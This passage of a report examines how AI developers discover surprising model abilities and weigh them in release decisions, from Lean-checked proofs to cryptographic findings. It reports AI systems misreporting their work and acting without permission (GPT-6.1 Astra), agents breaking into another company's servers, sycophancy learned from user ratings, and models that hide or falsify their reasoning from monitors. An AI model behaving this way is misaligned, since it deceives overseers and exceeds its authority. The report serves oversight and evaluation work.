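The result is theoretical. As an invented example, suppose the exponent were n divided by its base-2 logarithm. A problem with 1,024 variables would then take about 2¹⁰² steps instead of 2¹⁰²⁴, which is vastly fewer but still far more than any computer could perform.

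An internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens, with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result has a complete Lean proof. An internal OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

According to Anthropic's paper, quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed version. The comparison is the least reliable step, because copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors. Novaknown also reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced, a kind of difference that a careful human reader of the statement can find.

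OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study its result. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it describes such manuscripts as "raw research data". According to Yang Liang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, the experts leading the work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis are Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane, so few people are better placed to judge whether a formal statement captures it.

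A developer can therefore learn that its model has solved a problem before anyone understands the solution. Hexagon, the website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, lists human understanding of the paper as "some parts". Mathematicians still have most of their work to do, but a correct proof is enough for someone who only wants to know what the model can do.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an even more extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had found it. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he released about 17 million lines of Lean without a written paper. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, before anyone could have read it. Alpöge estimated that it would fill more than 250,000 pages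 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

The human contribution was also much larger than in the 3-SAT case. Alpöge describes guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one in which two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what an excellent mathematician can do with a model, while the 3-SAT algorithm is evidence of what a model can do alone. Most users could not have contributed what Alpöge did.

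### Answers already in print

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. OpenAI learned how much this matters in October 2025, after Kevin Weil, then a vice president at the company, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks which are open.

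Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and Sébastien Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, acknowledged that the model had found only solutions that were already in the literature.

GPT-5's search was still useful. Finding ten old solutions is hard work for a person, because each may be in an obscure journal or use different terms from the question. OpenAI's staff had mistaken a real ability to find published solutions for an ability to solve open problems. A Lean proof of each solution would not have exposed the mistake, because Lean doesn't check whether a proof is new.

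It makes sense to search the literature twice. A search before the run removes problems whose solutions are easy to find. After the run, a second search can show whether the main steps of the model's argument have already appeared, even in a paper that never mentions the original problem. During the August work on the Riemann zeta function, Claude's copies downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already published the result. But a model can miss a paper, as Bloom did, so it helps to ask specialists such as Conrey and Goldston as well. The developer can also search its own training data, which outsiders usually cannot do.

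Models have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. An OpenAI model, for example, resolved the unit distance conjecture in an 18-page proof. Epoch AI has turned the Erdős problems into a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, and warns that requiring a formal proof adds difficulty beyond solving the problem. The Lean version of the 18-page proof ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep earlier result that nobody had formalised. A model that could find such a proof but not formalise it would fail the test, so its score would understate its mathematical ability.

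### Four thousand attempts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers containing an internal model's results on 372 open problems. OpenAI also reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which made the release much closer to a systematic test than a single famous proof is. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most powerful version of OpenAI's chatbot, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

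Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It supplied a complete Lean proof for 42%. The success rate depends on which figure is used.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
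| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Any result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row is too strict as a measure of ability, because many of the results it leaves out are probably correct and OpenAI planned to add more Lean proofs. The first row is probably a little too generous. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. In notes quoted by Fortnow (2026) in *OpenAI Math Collection*, the company also warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

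Some of the papers also depend on one another. One proves that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof uses new results from two other papers in the same release, so a mathematician checking it has to check all three. An error in either of the other two could invalidate the proof.

The most striking number-theory result was a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, published six weeks before Alpöge's full proof. It showed that the zeta function has no zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's library, which leaves little room for a mismatch between the statement and the intended claim. But OpenAI did not use its usual procedure to obtain this result, which probably cost well above the average.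 Averages over the whole collection are therefore a poor guide to what its most impressive results required.

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result costs $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. If a failed attempt cost about as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent nearly 11 times that amount for each problem on which it published a result. That is still little compared with a mathematician's salary for the months such a problem might take.

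### What one solution establishes

A single correct and new solution is enough to show that a model has an ability. Luck can't explain the 3-SAT algorithm, because its long proof has too many steps that could have gone wrong.

One solution does not establish how often the model succeeds. If a developer tests a model on one problem and the model solves it, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar problems runs from 2.5% to 100%. If the developer tried an unknown number of problems and reported only one success, even the lower figure is too high.

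OpenAI's results from the summer of 2026 show why the number of problems attempted matters. An internal model solved ten problems on which the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. An unconfirmed rumour, repeated by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, put the number of problems attempted at about 500. If so, the success rate was 2% and the cost could have been as high as $100,000 per solution. That would not make the ten proofs any less correct, but it would change a university's decision about whether to pay for such a model.

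OpenAI reported the total number of problems for First Proof and again in October. Anthropic's record is less complete. Its August account openly describes Claude's failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the 650 failed ideas are a useful measure of effort, but they were all for that one problem. For the 3-SAT algorithm, Anthropic discloses the date and the number of tokens, but not how many other problems it gave the same model.

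A total is most useful when published with the list of problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the October success rate with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, which was about five times as high. The most likely explanation is that the earlier problems were easier or that OpenAI selected them differently, not that the model got worse. A developer could prevent such confusion by publishing its list before the run. It should also publish the prompts, which OpenAI did for only ten of the October results.

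Success in mathematics also does not show what the model can do in other fields. Automatic checking helps models learn mathematics and correct their own work, but it is not available for drafting a contract or planning a clinical trial. A model that refutes a famous hypothesis may be mediocre at either task, so its developer has to test each one separately. Abilities are more likely to carry over to fields that rely on the same mathematics, such as cryptography, the design and breaking of codes that protect information.

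### Weaknesses in working cryptography

Tests of dangerous skills normally use stand-ins for real targets. A model that breaks into a simulated network shows that it can hack, but no real company loses data, and the developer has until release to prepare safeguards. Anthropic's first major findings in cryptography didn't affect any system in use either. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes improved attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a deliberately shortened version of a common cipher.

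On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many of the companies' employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. The companies did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods.

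To learn whether a model can find a new weakness in a real system, a tester has to let it look for one, and if it succeeds, the tester then knows of a real weakness. Keeping the model private does not help much, because the finding is dangerous too. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so somebody else could discover them without either company's model. Governments and companies have to replace the affected cryptography, which takes years in a large organisation, because a quick software patch will not remove the weaknesses.

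The two developers therefore had to act on the result before deciding anything about release. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began strengthening the safeguards meant to stop those models from helping with new attacks. Both are moving their own systems to newer standards, which rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They had planned to finish in several years but now aim for the first half of 2027.

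On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but it and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true if the weaknesses are serious but take time or unusual resources to exploit. The companies' new deadline is probably a better guide to the danger than either description. They would hardly bring forward an expensive migration by years for a minor flaw, but the deadline would be earlier than mid-2027 if they expected attacks within days.

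The companies defend this kind of testing by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that people come to trust cryptography because it survives attempts to break it. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument depends on how soon others would have found the weaknesses. Two laboratories found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too, although it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones.

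Secrecy prevents most of the checks that mathematicians can apply to a published proof. Outsiders cannot repeat the work, search the literature for an earlier version or count the algorithms that the models failed to weaken. The failure count also matters less than in mathematics. If a model weakens only one widely used algorithm out of a hundred, everyone who relies on that algorithm still has to replace it.

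Before the next test of this kind, a developer can decide who may read the output, where to store it and which officials to call. It can also begin with experimental or shortened systems, as Anthropic did in its July work. Success on those is a warning that the same model, or its successor, may soon succeed on the real systems.

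## Weighing the findings and deciding on release

A discovery about a model affects its release only if it reaches someone who can change the plan. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 so quietly that many employees did not notice, including some in safety roles. According to one employee, others had started a betting pool on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported this in The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduces, and had interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press.

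OpenAI had misjudged demand for ChatGPT more than its ability. Staff knew the underlying model well, and it looked weak next to GPT-4, which they had had since August. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman later told Forbes, in an interview that Willison (2025) quotes. Most of the public had never talked to a language model and had nothing better to compare ChatGPT with. Brockman added that nobody at the company had thought it really useful, which is closer to a mistake about ability.

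Underestimating demand matters for safety because rare failures happen regularly when a model has many users. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 replies and each user sends ten messages in the first week. The company should expect 10 dangerous answers that week with 100,000 users, and 100 with a million. Safety staff can prepare for that only if someone tells them about the launch.

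### Who decides

OpenAI now has a formal procedure for the most dangerous abilities, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

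OpenAI applied this procedure to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. After internal tests, the company said it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting before the ability is proven, as OpenAI did, is a sensible default for dangerous abilities, since a low score may only mean that the testers used the model badly. Fortune (2026) reported that by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the critical threshold, and that the company planned to limit the release.

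The framework works well for abilities that OpenAI has already listed and knows how to test, but it offers less guidance when a tester notices something that has no category or score.

### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o that scored well but left some testers vaguely uneasy. It trusted the scores and released the update, which turned out to be sycophantic. In its review, OpenAI described that decision as "the wrong call".

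OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, but a flattering model can also harm well-meaning people. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but it used those tests more to track long-term progress than to block a particular launch.

The favourable user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial was an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of everyone else. A model that has learned to win users' approval will do well in such a test whether or not its answers deserve approval. OpenAI believes that training on the ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

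Testing each change separately had not revealed the problem either. The update combined several improvements, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the flattery.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a fault lasting a few days could affect many of them.

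### When an impression should outweigh a score

Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers. That is right about this case, but a company that always sided with its testers would delay many good models. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on.

Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious hidden fault. Testers say that something feels off about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. After such a complaint, the probability of a fault is

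(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

Now the update passes a formal test. If the test catches 80% of such faults and never fails a sound update, a pass lowers the probability of a fault from 25% to about 6%. If faulty updates pass as often as sound ones, the probability stays at 25%, however high the score.

A decision-maker should therefore ask whether the model would have scored worse if the testers were right. GPT-4o would not have, because none of the launch tests tracked flattery, and flattery probably raised the ratings in the user trial.

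The decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If releasing a faulty update does ten times as much damage as a delay, and the delay would be long enough to find the fault, waiting is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault is above 10%, so the company should wait at 25% and release at 6%.

Complaints are weaker evidence when testers also object to many good updates. If they objected to 60% of the good updates too, a complaint would leave the probability at 10%, where it started. Few companies can know these rates without recording what testers said before each launch and which remarks turned out to be justified.

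Developers can also often turn an impression into a measurement. Staff who suspected flattery could have given the old and new versions the same few hundred messages from people with mistaken beliefs or reckless plans, and counted how often each version agreed. This would have taken days. But the testers had said only that the model felt off, so someone would first have had to work out with them what was bothering them.

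OpenAI has since promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to block a launch on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try some models early and send comments.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model wrote better than its predecessor and completed more difficult tasks without human help. But researchers had raised concerns during internal testing because the model was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when doing so might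 be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged that the model had improved on "laziness" (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The improvement and one of the faults may have had the same cause. A model that gives up less easily will finish more tasks, but it is also more likely to get around a restriction that somebody put there for a reason. Both would look like progress on a benchmark that counts only finished tasks. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

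The main difference from the GPT-4o case is that OpenAI now had tests for the behaviour that worried its researchers. It could compare the new model with its predecessor and name two areas where the new model was worse. In 2025 the testers had only a feeling to weigh against favourable numbers. The size of the launch probably mattered too. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, while GPT-6.1 Astra was a major release after a summer of incidents with AI agents.

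OpenAI had other reasons to show restraint. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and Altman had joined calls for slower development earlier that month. But any good publicity from the decision meant giving up a prominent release shortly before the company's developer conference. The test results are the most plausible main reason for the decision.

Outsiders still can't judge how strict the decision was. Jain's statement gives neither scores nor a threshold, so an earlier model that OpenAI did release might have failed the same tests. News reports disagreed on whether the company had delayed the model or cancelled it, and IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) found no new release date in those reports. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so in practice it skipped this model.

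### Deadlines set by competitors

A finding can also come too late to affect the release decision. The best-documented case is the first release of GPT-4o, in May 2024. In *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) report that safety teams had only nine days to test the model and worked 20 hours or more a day. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training ended.

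According to their sources, OpenAI chose to launch on 13 May largely to draw attention away from the new AI features that Google was about to present at its developer conference on the 14th. The safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she told them that the date could not move.

OpenAI had not finished or verified all the tests of GPT-4o by launch day, though the preliminary assessment was that the model was safe to release. Later, a safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to do things. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", and its policy was not to release a model with a "high" rating.

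OpenAI disputed this account. It told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates, and that it had followed a deliberate process for GPT-4o. It blamed the higher persuasion scores on a flaw in the later tests. It also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely.

The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but several people confirmed parts of the timeline. OpenAI could be right that the tests were flawed, but completing the persuasion tests before launch would have given it a chance to find such a flaw while the result could still affect the decision. The argument from safe use is weaker. People who have been persuaded of something false by a chatbot are unlikely to report it, so a lack of complaints is little evidence about persuasion.

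OpenAI faced similar complaints about o1, a reasoning model it released that September. One source said that Altman pushed for a quick launch to impress potential investors, and that the company overruled teams who thought the model was not ready. Post-training staff were still refining o1 weeks after the release, although that work normally ends before launch. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that OpenAI had tested the model rigorously and delivered it safely.

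Nine days can be enough to run a fixed set of automated tests, but it may not leave time to investigate a strange result. Someone has to read the model's answers, try better prompts and perhaps call in a specialist, and a surprise on the seventh day leaves only two days to do this. A fixed launch date also limits the effect of tests that finish in time. If no result can delay the launch, the tests can influence only the safeguards and the wording of the announcement.

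Companies sometimes delay training despite competition. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. But these pauses followed a public incident. Examples of a company giving up weeks of work because of an employee's suspicion are harder to find.

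### Use inside the company before release

Withholding a model from release does not end the risk, because the developer's staff may keep using it. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at the companies and in the wider research community were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

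The sources also described models that are very hard to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced ones hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or write a misleading version of it, which weakens the evidence behind every later decision.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they do not show what share of employees agree, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Some of the sources thought the control problems were fixable, while others feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

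OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

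The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's point. One of the models that played a key role had never been released or publicly named, according to Fortune, and OpenAI has since deactivated it.

OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment test before staff can use it. The company also isolates such models more strictly and monitors everything they do, including their written reasoning. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should also have to document the safety of a large reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. It would like these documents to become "safety cases", structured, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that AI models are harder to analyse with the same rigour.

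Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but sets an extremely high bar for those it ships to users. Her statement leaves open whether employees may keep using GPT-6.1 Astra. A lower bar for staff can be reasonable, since a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than the public. But employees may connect a model to source code, training systems and the company's other models, which very few customers can do.

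Internal use also limits what a developer learns, because a few thousand employees will not try everything that millions of customers would. Outsiders learn even less, because they hear only about abilities the company chooses to announce.

### What disclosure laws would reveal

Two American state laws require developers to disclose some of this information. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

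SB 53 also covers internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million.

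These laws could lead a developer to disclose an unexpected ability if it is dangerous and the developer has already found it. For example, if tests before release showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a Californian developer could not simply leave this out of its published summary. But neither law requires developers to search for abilities that nobody has imagined, and neither would normally cover a surprising ability in mathematics or flattery.

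OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with SB 53. The framework covers hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it also depends on legal thresholds for computing power, so a small model with a surprising ability might not be subject to the legal requirements at all.

Developers send the Californian summaries for an unreleased model to a state office, not to the public. Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, and the law defines an incident narrowly. If an agent broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, the break-in might not count unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December would also be hard to fit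 into the definition, since finding a weakness doesn't by itself harm anyone.

The protection for employees may be the most useful provision for dealing with surprises, because staff usually learn of a strange result long before it appears in any report. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. But the protection covers only catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law, so a tester who notices a model behaving slightly oddly still has to persuade a manager.

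### What to ask for before approving a release

An executive or board member who has to approve a release cannot read every test result. They should ask for:

- **An afternoon with the model.** One member of OpenAI's board had seen GPT-4 demonstrated but had not used it. The version should be the one the company plans to release, with tasks of the decision-maker's own choosing.
- **The testers' doubts in their own words**, including those that nobody could reproduce, with a note on what the company did about each.
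- **The weak point of each reassuring score.** The team should name a serious fault that the model could have and still pass the test.
- **The effort behind each claim that a dangerous ability is absent**, such as the number of attempts, the token budget and whether scores were still rising when testing stopped.
- **A list of unfinished tests**, with the name of someone who can postpone the launch if one of them goes badly.
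- **An account of internal use so far**, covering who has the model, which systems it can reach and what has already gone wrong. If embedded evaluators have seen the same evidence, their disagreements belong here too.
- **A plan for withdrawal** that states which findings would trigger it and who can order it on a Sunday night. If the company is going to publish the weights, no such plan is possible, and the other answers need to be correspondingly stronger.
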